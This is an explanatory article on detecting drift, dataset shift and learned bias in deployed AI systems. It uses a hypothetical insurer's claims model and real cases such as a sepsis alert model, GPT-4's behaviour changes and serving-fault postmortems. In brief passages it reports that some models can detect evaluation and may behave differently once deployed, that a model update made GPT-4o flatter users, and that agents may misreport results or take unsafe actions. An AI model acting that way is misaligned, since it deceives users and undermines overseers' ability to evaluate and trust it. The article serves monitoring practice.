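# Detecting drift and learned bias in deployed AI systems, and why unnoticed errors cost more when AI agents act

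## How a deployed AI system can fail without an error message

A deployed AI system is a model in real use, together with the data pipeline that feeds it, its prompts and tools, and the software that delivers its answers. Such a system can go wrong in two broad ways while still answering on time and in the right format. Its performance or behaviour can change over time, which is called model drift. It can also have a learned bias, a systematic error in one direction or against one group that it acquired from its data, labels or feedback.

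A hypothetical insurer uses a model to sort 10,000 claims a day. The insurer pays routine claims at once and sends claims that need investigation to a human adjuster. The model missorts 500 claims a day, or 5%. Each day auditors draw 100 claims at random and check them by hand. On average they find five errors, and the other 495 are in claims they didn't check.

### Training, testing and deployment

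A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training, developers feed in past cases with their correct answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs match most of those answers. For the claims model the past cases are files that adjusters have already decided. The developers then test the model on other old files, which they kept out of training, and deploy it if the result is good enough. From then on the weights usually stay fixed. The model learns nothing from the claims it sorts, and the same file gets the same answer in March as in January. (Models that generate text normally add some randomness, so one input can produce several outputs, but their weights stay fixed too.)

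Fixed weights do not guarantee steady quality, because a test result depends on the test files as much as on the model. A little notation makes this exact. Let X be the input, which for the insurer is everything in a claim file, and Y the correct answer, "routine" or "investigate". The joint distribution P(X,Y) records how often each combination of input and correct answer turns up. It splits into two factors:

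P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) is the share of claims that are of a given kind. P(Y|X) is how often a given answer is correct for claims of that kind. If 2,000 of the 10,000 daily claims concern water damage, P(X) for water damage is 0.2. If one in ten of those needs investigation, P(Y|X) is 0.1. The product, 0.02, is the share of all claims that concern water damage and need investigation, or 200 a day.

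As long as the weights and the software around them stay the same, the system applies one fixed rule, f, that turns each input x into an answer f(x). Its error rate is then

error rate = Σ P(x,y) · [f(x) ≠ y]

where the sum runs over every combination of input and correct answer, and the bracket equals 1 if the system's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The launch test estimates this sum for the mix of cases in the test files. If real claims arrive in other proportions, or if the correct answer for some kind of claim changes, the same f can have a different error rate. IEEE's *Concept drift*, a short reference entry, describes the same effect: accuracy degrades when the process behind the data shifts, "even though the model itself has not changed". Researchers classify such changes by which part of P(X,Y) has moved.

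Large language models can also do well in tests and then fail in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes the gap largely to controlled test environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. It also cites findings that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that those models behave differently once deployed.

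### Correct answers that come late or never

The correct answer for a case is its ground-truth label. During development every case has one, because the developers built their test from files that had already been decided. After deployment, the label has to come from another source and may arrive late. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes immediate labels, delayed labels and labels with infinite delay, which never arrive.

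The time it takes to learn whether a decision was correct depends on the industry. A card company learns of a fraudulent payment when the customer disputes it, days or weeks later. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the interval between a decision and its label the "blind period". It puts this period at months to years for insurance claims, without citing a source, and notes that clinical outcomes may take years to appear.

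Missing labels are a worse problem than late ones. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) points out that a model's own decisions can determine which labels ever arrive. For example, a lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. An error rate computed from only the labeled cases can therefore be far from the true rate.

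The claims model has this problem too. Suppose it refers 1,000 claims a day to adjusters, 200 of them needlessly, and passes 9,000 as routine, of which 300 should have gone to an adjuster. The adjusters discover the 200 over the following weeks as they close the files. Nobody reopens a paid claim without a reason, so most of the 300 never get a label. The error rate calculated from the adjusters' findings alone is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. If a new kind of fraud then doubles the number of claims wrongly passed as routine to 600, that rate is still 20%.

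The random audit avoids this problem because the auditors draw from both piles. In an average sample of 100, they find three wrongly paid claims and two needless referrals. But the sample is small, only 1% of the day's work, so the count varies by chance. The auditors may well find two errors on Monday and nine on Tuesday with no change in the model.

Some organisations deliberately collect the missing labels. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Two of the teams did not act on the model's predictions for a small share of cases, so that they could see what happened without its intervention. Others saw the value of this, but regulation or the risk of losses prevented them from doing it.

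Free-form text poses a different problem. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops complained of a lack of good ground-truth data. Without such data, an evaluator often has no reliable reference for deciding whether a language model's answer is correct, and waiting longer does not provide one.

### What ordinary software monitoring measures

Operators of ordinary software can usually tell when it breaks without knowing what the correct output is. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, recommends four signals above all others: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (how many requests fail) and saturation (how close the machines are to capacity). Suppose the claims service mislabels 500 of its usual 10,000 claims, but responds to each in a fifth of a second, always returns a valid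 "routine" or "investigate", and runs its servers at half load. A dashboard of these four signals would show a healthy service.

Google's guidance accounts for this. A web server marks a successful response with the status code 200, but the chapter counts a 200 response with the wrong content as an error. According to the chapter, only an end-to-end test, which checks the whole service from the user's side, will catch it. Such a test is easy to write for a web page because the engineer knows what the page should contain. A test for a claim needs the correct decision, and nobody has that label yet.

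A system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictive performance, fairness or safety deteriorates, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources. Rao and colleagues distinguish operational monitoring, which checks whether the service runs steadily, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. Many tools exist for functionality monitoring, but there is little evidence of how well they work. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented an approach or a tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, and only nine tested theirs in live production.

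In Leest and colleagues' focus groups, one practitioner recalled that the team had added some filters to a data pipeline and noticed only "after a few months" that one of them was excluding a quarter of the data. Another said "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", meaning that the team learned of a fault when someone elsewhere in the company saw an odd output. Faults in the data itself, such as stale or empty tables, came up in six of the seven sessions. These recollections come from a small group, recruited partly through LinkedIn and the researchers' own contacts, so they don't show how common such faults are. They do show that a serious fault can go unnoticed for months in an organisation that employs people to watch for it.

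### Change, decline, and error from the start

People who suspect a problem tend to confuse three questions: whether the data has changed, whether performance has fallen, and whether the system was wrong from the start. An operator answers the first two by comparing current data or behaviour with that of an earlier reference period, often the weeks around launch. This comparison cannot reveal a fault that was already present in the reference period. Any of the three problems can occur without the others, as the claims model shows.

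Suppose a hailstorm raises the share of claims for dented cars from 10% to 30%. The distribution of inputs, P(X), has changed a lot, and a statistical comparison with the reference period would raise an alarm. But the model sorts dented-car claims as accurately as it sorts the rest, so it still misplaces 500 claims in 10,000. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a monitoring method meant to flag only the changes that make a model worse. Solozobov notes that treating every change in the data as a decline in performance leads to false alarms and unnecessary retraining.

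Performance can also fall while the mix of claims stays the same. Suppose the model gives each claim a suspicion score, and the insurer's software refers every claim above a cut-off. An employee raises the cut-off to shorten the adjusters' queue. Errors rise from 500 to 800 a day because the rule f that the system applies has changed, even though the correct answers and the model's weights have not. A practitioner at a financial technology firm told Leest and colleagues that a misconfigured decision rule is a technically valid change and the system behaves normally, but the resulting action is wrong.

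A system can also be wrong from the start. Suppose that for years adjusters sent claims from one district to investigation without good reason, and the model learned to do the same because it was trained on their decisions. Of the district's 400 claims a day, the model needlessly refers 100, an error rate of 25%. On the other 9,600 claims it makes 400 errors, about 4%. The launch test also used the adjusters' decisions as the correct answers, so it counted the 100 referrals as correct and reported an overall error rate of 4% when the true rate was 5%. Neither the data nor the performance has changed since then, so comparisons with the launch period show no problem.

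The overall figure does little to help find such a fault. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring research, notes that failures often occur in a small part of the input space, where system-wide metrics do not show them. The insurer's daily audit includes about four files from the district. On average one of them is wrong, and an auditor who shares the old habit will mark it as correct.

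### Systems that act

The claims model only sorts files. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, includes only systems that perform most tasks independently, have write access to a computer and can choose their tools. These systems may still rely on a person for critical decisions. An agent in the insurer's office might open the claim, look up the policy, request a missing invoice, authorise the payment and write to the customer.

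A model can do none of this without a harness, the software around it that supplies its prompts, memory, tools and settings. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) responds to confusion over "harness" and "scaffold", while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. Anthropic also notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A change to the harness can therefore alter what the agent does even if nobody changes the model.

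An AI agent can also fail unnoticed because its final message may not match the actual result. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with a message that the flight is booked, but only the database shows whether a reservation exists. Naveed and colleagues list other faults that a good final response can hide, including endless loops, tool calls with invalid arguments, and unsafe actions used to reach a correct answer.

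When an AI system only gives advice, the person using it may catch a mistake before acting on it. An AI agent can change a payment or a record before anyone has checked, and its next steps then start from the changed state.

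## Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

To classify changes in P(X,Y), the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers, researchers split it either into P(X) and P(Y|X), as above, or into a second pair of factors:

P(X,Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(Y) is the share of all claims that have a given correct answer, and P(X|Y) is how often claims with that answer look a particular way. The usual definitions are:

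- Covariate shift: P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. (A covariate is an input variable.) After a hard frost more claims concern burst pipes, but a burst-pipe claim needs investigation as often as before.
- Label shift, or prior probability shift: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. More claims need investigation, but they look like the claims that needed it before, and routine claims look like earlier routine claims.
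- Concept drift: P(Y|X) changes, so the same file can have a different correct answer. A new law obliges the insurer to investigate claims that it used to pay at once.

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) connects the definitions to cause and effect. In medical diagnosis, the disease (Y) causes the symptoms (X), so the paper treats a disease becoming more common as label shift. Where the inputs determine the answer, it treats a change in the inputs as covariate shift.

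The kinds overlap, because label shift normally changes P(Y|X) too. Of the insurer's 10,000 daily claims, 1,100 need investigation: 800 that the model rightly refers and 300 that it misses. Suppose the receipt is missing from 60% of those 1,100 claims and from 10% of the 8,900 routine ones. Then 1,550 claims have no receipt, and 660 of them, or 43%, need investigation. Now suppose the number that need investigation doubles to 2,200 of the 10,000, but each group looks as it did before. Then 2,100 claims have no receipt, and 1,320 of them, or 63%, need investigation. If the insurer knew only that a claim had no receipt, the better answer would have switched from "routine" to "investigate". The model still gets the same fraction of each group wrong, but it now makes about 775 errors a day instead of 500.

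### The dispute over the term

Many authors use "concept drift" for any change in P(X,Y). *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) formally defines it that way, and calls a change in P(Y|X) "real" concept drift and a change in P(X) "virtual" drift. Its abstract, however, uses the narrower sense of a change in the relation between inputs and the target. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses the broad sense because a growing number of publications did. Moreno-Torres and colleagues prefer "dataset shift" for any change in P(X,Y) and "concept shift" for the narrower sense.

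The other terms are no more settled. Gama and colleagues found that some authors define virtual drift as a change that moves the decision boundary, and others as a change that leaves the target concept alone. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a paper that defines covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), the reverse of the usual meaning. They make a similar slip themselves, holding P(X|Y) constant in their formal definition of label shift but P(Y|X) constant in their closing summary. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) includes a table of rival names in which "concept shift" is listed both for a change in P(Y|X) and for any sudden change.

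So a "concept drift detected" alert may refer to a hailstorm or to a new law, depending on which definition the software uses. The narrow sense is more useful to an operator because it covers only the cases where old labels may no longer be correct.

### Sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring change

All these changes can happen at different speeds. A sudden change replaces one distribution with another at once, as when a law takes effect on 1 January. In an incremental change, the distribution passes through many intermediate states. Gama and colleagues give the example of a sensor that slowly wears out and becomes less accurate. For the insurer, rising garage prices might make a high repair bill slightly less suspicious each month.

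A gradual change involves no intermediate states. Two distinct distributions coexist, and the new one supplies a growing share of the cases while both stay stable, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) explains. In symbols:

P_t = (1 − a_t) P_old + a_t P_new

where a_t rises from 0 to 1. This happens if the insurer rewrites its policy terms and each customer moves to the new terms at the yearly renewal. For twelve months some claims fall under the old terms and others under the new, but none falls under anything in between.

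In recurring change, an earlier distribution returns, as when burst pipes become common again each winter. According to Lu and colleagues, research on this pattern concentrates on quickly finding the old concept that matches best, so that a system can reuse what it learned before.

Definitions of these types of drift vary. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) criticises earlier definitions of gradual drift as ambiguous, and some researchers treat incremental drift as a type of gradual drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) measures the speed of a transition by the number of samples it takes, so a change that lasts a week spans 70,000 claims at this insurer and perhaps a few dozen at a small one. Gama and colleagues do not count one-off anomalies as drift, because a system should not adapt to a single unusual day. However, the first few cases of a gradual change can look just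 like these anomalies.

### Harm from a change in inputs alone

A common claim is that a model gets worse only when P(Y|X) changes. Lu and colleagues come close to saying this. They write that a change in P(X) "does not affect the decision boundary", which separates inputs with one correct answer from inputs with the other, and they associate falling accuracy with a change in P(Y|X).

They are right about the boundary. If P(Y|X) is the same for every kind of claim, then the best answer for every kind is the same too. But a trained model only approximates the best answers, and it tends to do worse on inputs that were rare in its training data. Let e(x) be the share of wrong answers among claims of kind x. Then

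error rate = Σ P(x) e(x)

Covariate shift leaves each e(x) as it was and changes the weights P(x). Suppose the claims model errs on 4% of familiar claims and 14% of unfamiliar ones, and the unfamiliar share rises from 10% to 40%:

| | Familiar claims (4% wrong) | Unfamiliar claims (14% wrong) | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 9,000 claims, 360 errors | 1,000 claims, 140 errors | 500 errors (5%) |
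| After the change | 6,000 claims, 240 errors | 4,000 claims, 560 errors | 800 errors (8%) |

The insurer now has 300 more errors a day, although the correct answer for each claim has not changed and the model is as accurate as before on each kind of claim.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues also argue that covariate shift can lower accuracy, but their explanation doesn't work because their example has the optimal boundary moving while P(Y|X) stays the same for every x. The boundary can move only if the better answer switches for some x, which requires a change in P(Y|X). In the claims example, accuracy can fall without the optimal boundary moving, because the model is less accurate for some inputs than for others.

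The same formula shows when a large change in inputs is harmless. The hailstorm left the error rate at 5% because e(x) for dented-car claims equals the average. A change in inputs can also lower the error rate, which would fall to 4% if the unfamiliar claims disappeared.

In the opposite case, the mix of claims stays as it was at launch, but a new regulation requires the insurer to investigate every storm claim above a certain amount. The insurer receives 300 of these a day, and until now the model correctly sorted them all as routine. Once the regulation takes effect, all 300 answers are wrong, and errors again rise from 500 to 800. The files look the same as last month's, so comparing inputs would not reveal the change.

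Changes of this type have happened in medicine. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, mentions the fifth edition of the American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5, which created the diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder. The new diagnosis absorbed Asperger syndrome, so a model trained on the old diagnoses could give an outdated answer for a child whose condition had not changed.

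Concept drift isn't always harmful either. Suppose the model passes every claim of a certain type as routine, and the share of those claims that need investigation falls from 10% to 5%. P(Y|X) has changed, but the model's error rate on those claims has halved.

### The sepsis model that a hospital switched off

Real cases seldom fit just one of these definitions. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial system. It warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, write that the hospital switched the alerts off because many were spurious. They attribute the spurious alerts to changes in patients' demographic characteristics during the COVID-19 pandemic,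 which is a change in P(X). They also write that the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis had fundamentally changed, which is a change in P(Y|X).

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

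Cancelled elective surgery can explain part of the rise in the percentage without any fault in the model, because it kept many healthier patients out of hospital. If the only change had been the absence of patients who set off no alerts, the same 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients would have come to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, false alarms or both. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell which from their counts. Nurses did have more alerts to deal with, which is a good reason to pause a system even without evidence that it has become less accurate.

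Whether an alert was false also depends on what counts as sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* that the formal definitions cover sepsis from any infection, but many clinicians have equated it with bacterial infection. In records from five Massachusetts hospitals, they found that 28% of COVID-19 hospitalisations met their criteria for sepsis caused by the virus. From March to May 2020, such cases made up 5% of all admissions, on top of about 7% with presumed bacterial sepsis. If sepsis of any kind counts, sepsis had become much more common and many of the extra alerts may have been right. That would be closer to label shift, although patients with viral sepsis may not look like earlier sepsis patients. If only bacterial sepsis counts, a fever had become weaker evidence for it, which is concept drift.

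The type of drift also depends on which inputs are recorded. If a model receives COVID-19 test results, a surge of feverish patients who test positive is covariate shift, because such patients are a new kind of input. If the model does not receive the results, the same temperature and pulse now correspond to different outcomes, so P(Y|X) changes. Bayram and colleagues call influences that are missing from the available data "hidden context".

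A change in sepsis coding can also be mistaken for label shift. The supplement to Finlayson and colleagues' letter cites a study of new sepsis codes and payment categories introduced by the US Medicare and Medicaid agency. Diagnoses of non-severe sepsis doubled almost immediately, and reported mortality among patients with a sepsis diagnosis fell. P(Y) had risen, but label shift also requires that patients with the diagnosis look the same as before. The fall in mortality suggests that hospitals had begun applying the label to milder cases, and if so, the same patient would now get a different label.

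### Fraudsters who adapt

In fraud detection, drift can be a response to the model itself. *An overview of concept drift applications* (Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama) lists adversaries among the sources of drift, such as card fraudsters who try new actions to get past the security system.

Suppose a fraud ring discovers that the insurer's model usually passes small claims with photographs. The insurer receives 2,000 of these a day, of which 20, or 1%, are fraudulent. The ring switches 200 of its daily claims to this type and stops sending the larger claims that the model used to catch. Now 220 of the 2,200 small claims with photographs are fraudulent, so the probability of fraud within this group has risen tenfold, to 10%. The group's share of all claims has risen only from 20% to 22%, which could happen in an ordinary week, and the overall fraud rate, P(Y), has not changed.

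Judged by the recorded inputs, this is mainly concept drift, with a small change in P(X). It is not label shift, because fraudulent claims no longer look as they did. If the insurer also recorded bank account numbers, and the ring's claims all named the same few accounts, then groups of claims that share an account would be a new kind of input. Such groups would have deserved investigation at any time, so the same attack would count as covariate shift.

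Moreno-Torres and colleagues expect adversaries, who can alter the data as they like, to produce changes of every type. The same researchers considered simultaneous changes in P(X) and P(Y|X) rare and, at the time, "impossible to solve". Lu and colleagues write that the two occur together in many real applications. The sepsis and fraud cases fit Lu and colleagues' view better.

### Choosing a test and a repair

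Identifying the type of shift helps an operator decide what evidence to collect and whether the old labels are still usable. Covariate shift changes the inputs, so statistical tests can detect it without labels. The old labels remain valid, and developers can give more weight to past cases that resemble the new mix or collect more examples of the unfamiliar kinds. After label shift, they can often adjust the model to the new frequency of each answer. Concept drift in the narrow sense may leave the inputs unchanged, so developers need new labels to detect it. They also need new labels to repair the model, because retraining on the old ones would reproduce the old rule.

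Analysts often can't tell from inputs alone which kind of change has occurred, because different joint distributions can produce exactly the same distribution of inputs (Tasche, 2023). They have to add an assumption, usually about cause and effect. If the rise in claims without a receipt from 1,550 to 2,100 a day is label shift, 2,200 claims a day now need investigation. If customers have instead become careless with receipts, and a claim without one is as likely to need investigation as before, the change is covariate shift and the number is about 1,300. The insurer would need far more adjusters under label shift. Auditing 100 claims without a receipt would help to settle which it is, since about 63 should need investigation under label shift and about 43 under covariate shift.

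With labels from both periods, an analyst can also divide a decline in performance between its causes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) does this by comparing the old and new error rates on a common mix of inputs, S. The calculation first changes the mix from the old one to S using the old error rates, then switches to the new error rates on S, and finally changes the mix from S to the new one. The first and last steps measure the effect of the change in P(X), and the second measures the effect of the change in P(Y|X).

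Suppose the unfamiliar share of claims rises from 10% to 40%, as before, and a new rule also raises the model's error rate on those claims from 14% to 20%. Total error rises from 5% to 10.4%. If 25% of the claims in S are unfamiliar, the three steps add 1.5, 1.5 and 2.4 percentage points. The first and third steps come from the changed mix and account for 3.9 of the 5.4 points, while the second comes from the new rule and accounts for 1.5. A different S would change this split somewhat. An insurer that only updated its labels for the new rule would leave most of the decline in place.

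## Model drift when the system itself changes

Model drift can happen when the world changes while f, the rule that the system applies, stays the same, as when a new regulation changed which storm claims need investigation. It can also happen when someone changes f by altering the system's weights, the software that serves it, its prompt or its harness. The insurer's employee changed f by raising the cut-off.

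An operator can tell whether the rule or the claims have changed by saving a set of old claims and running them through the system again. If the old claims still get the same answers, the rule has not changed and any new errors come from the new claims. A model that adds randomness to its answers needs several runs. An organisation that rents a model from an AI company especially needs this check, because the company can change the rule without announcing it.

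### Models that age while their weights stay fixed

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated thousands of deployments to find out how quickly models lose accuracy without retraining. They used four common types of model: linear regression, random forests and gradient boosting (both of which combine many decision trees), and neural networks. They applied each type to 32 datasets, covering flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four hospital facilities, and two weather measurements from Basel. Every model predicted a number, such as the next day's closing price.

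For each simulated deployment, the researchers picked a random launch date t₀, trained a model on the year of data before it, and tested the model on data from a randomly chosen later date t₁. They did this 20,000 times, and each time calculated

E_rel = MSE(t₁) / MSE(t₀)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the prediction and the true value. An E_rel of 1 means the model is as accurate as it was at launch, and an E_rel of 2 means its MSE has doubled.

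Vela and colleagues tested four types of model on 32 datasets and report degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs. Some models declined slowly. One neural network predicted well for about a year and then declined sharply, while a linear regression on the same data stayed accurate. In other pairs, the median error stayed fairly low but the gap between good and bad results widened, so an operator who watched only the median would have noticed little change. Some errors rose and fell on a 365-day cycle, even where the original data showed no obvious seasonal pattern.

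The 91% describes the pairs that Vela and colleagues tested, not deployed AI systems in general. They did not sample deployed systems, and 26 of their 32 datasets came from airports and the stock market. None of their models sorted cases into categories or generated text. They kept only pairs in which the model explained 70% to 90% of the variation at launch, and left out datasets with abrupt changes, which would probably have shown more degradation. They also never retrained a model after launch, which many operators would do. The paper states no threshold for counting a pair as degraded, so the 91% may include pairs with small declines. It calls a model accurate while E_rel stays below 2, but uses that limit only in a separate analysis of two datasets.

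Vela and colleagues call ageing a separate phenomenon, which drift in the data can trigger but not entirely explain. Their evidence is that two models can age differently on the same data. This shows that the choice of model matters, but the average error of a model with fixed weights can change only if P(X,Y), the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, has changed. More likely, the same change in the data affects inputs that one model handles well and the other handles poorly. The paper's practical advice still holds. Many models declined even on datasets chosen because they looked stable, so an operator can't infer from steady-looking data that a model is still accurate.

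### Updates that change a model's behaviour

Companies often change the language models they provide. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several methods: fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), reinforcement learning (further training by reward), quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to save computing), distillation (training one model to imitate another) and a new system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Most customers reach the model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests, so they see only the answers. An update can also have unintended effects, as when OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in April 2025.

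In 2023 many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse since its release. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by giving them the same questions. Some of the results for GPT-4 were:

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Opinion survey: questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
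| Sensitive questions: answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Programming problems: code passed as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Programming problems: code passed after removal of extra text | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Questions that need several look-ups: exact answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam: correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The two rows on programming show how a model can improve and still break a customer's software. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version put formatting marks around the code, and the automatic judge rejected most of its answers. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June code passed more often than the March code. In the look-up task, the March version had the formatting problems. In one example, it found the correct answer, but the surrounding software could not read it.

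Many answers can also change when a score changes only a little. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, some from wrong to right. Part of such differences is due to chance. When Chen and colleagues gave the opinion survey to the same version of GPT-3.5 twice, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% differed.

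These tasks cover only some of what people did with ChatGPT. *ChatLog* (2023), which recorded ChatGPT's answers to standard benchmarks daily and monthly, found much smaller shifts, mostly below 5% according to Chen and colleagues.

### Changed behaviour and lost capability

News reports took the study as proof that ChatGPT had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the study did not show this. They distinguish capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, how it responds to a particular prompt. A model acquires its capabilities in long and expensive initial training, which the developer never repeats. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. They therefore expect behaviour to vary a lot over time and capabilities to stay largely the same.

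Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection was that all 500 test numbers in the first version of the study were prime. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June GPT-4 almost always answered "composite". Because the original test used only primes, this switch from one habitual guess to another looked like a collapse in mathematical skill.

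Chen and colleagues' revised version of October 2023 added 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. This result probably differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's because the revised study drew its composites at random, and most composites have a small factor such as 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, which rules out about 19 in 20 composites in that range. The March version apparently identified many composites with small factors but few without them. The June version called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, which gives about 50% accuracy when half of them are prime.

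Most of the fall was linked to a change in how the model answered. The prompt asked it to think step by step. The March version's answers averaged 638 characters, while the June version's averaged about four, enough for "[No]". Without the request for steps, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, so about three quarters of the decline appeared only when the prompt asked for reasoning. The study did not look for another prompt that would make the June version reason, so its results don't show whether the capability was gone. Zou told Scientific American, for *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* (2023), that it is "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse.

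Narayanan and Kapoor concede that either kind of change can break customers' software. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the model had to answer yes or no in square brackets. The June version capitalised the word, and the share of answers in the requested form fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. Suppose the insurer used a language model, and its software treated a claim as routine unless it found the exact word "investigate" in the model's answer. If an update made the model capitalise the word, all 10,000 claims would pass as routine, including the 1,100 that need investigation. Errors would rise from 500 to 1,100 a day, even though the model classified every claim as before.

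The distinction matters for the repair. An engineer can fix the capital letter in minutes, but if the model could no longer recognise suspicious claims, the insurer would have to train it further or replace it.

### Changes that customers can only infer

The programmer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker, but he complained about the lack of release notes and asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changes in undocumented ways. OpenAI offers dated snapshots, versions of a model that are supposed to stay fixed, but Narayanan and Kapoor noted that it kept them available for only a few months.

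Some evidence suggests that even a dated snapshot can change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment run on the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The effect under study was strong in May and exactly zero in every June run. The paper calls a silent model update the "only plausible explanation". However, a change in OpenAI's serving software could produce the same result with the same weights, and a fault in the experiment's own software could also explain eight exact zeros. OpenAI has not confirmed a change.

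Other reports also suggest drift. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests on one day and failed a security test the next. The paper gives a change in Anthropic's infrastructure as the suspected cause, but a single failure could be ordinary randomness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. According to the same paper, none of these outside studies reports the smallest change its method can detect.

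Undisclosed changes also undermine safety documents. As *Silent Updates* (2026) points out, the model a company evaluated and described may not be the one its customers now receive.

### Three serving faults in 2025

Providers seldom explain what went wrong inside their systems. Anthropic has done so in detail twice, in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026). A postmortem is an engineering account of a failure, written after the repair. The two postmortems cover six faults:

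| Fault | Began | Fixed | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September; fix in place everywhere by 18 September | Worse answers, often for a whole conversation |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| Faulty selection of words | 25 or 26 August 2025 (the postmortem gives both) | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Answers of inconsistent quality |
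| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Less intelligent answers |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Worse code |

The faults of 2025 lay in the software and servers that run the Claude models. The routing error sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how the service spreads requests across its servers, which unintentionally raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had long runs of bad answers while others had none. About 30% of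 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message in this period.

The insurer would find it hard to notice if 0.8% of its claims were misrouted. If 80 of its 10,000 daily claims went to a badly configured server that missorted 25% of them instead of 5%, those claims would produce 20 errors instead of four, raising the daily total from 500 to 516. The audit of 100 claims would include, on average, less than one misrouted claim a day. If 16% of claims went to the same server, it would add 320 errors a day.

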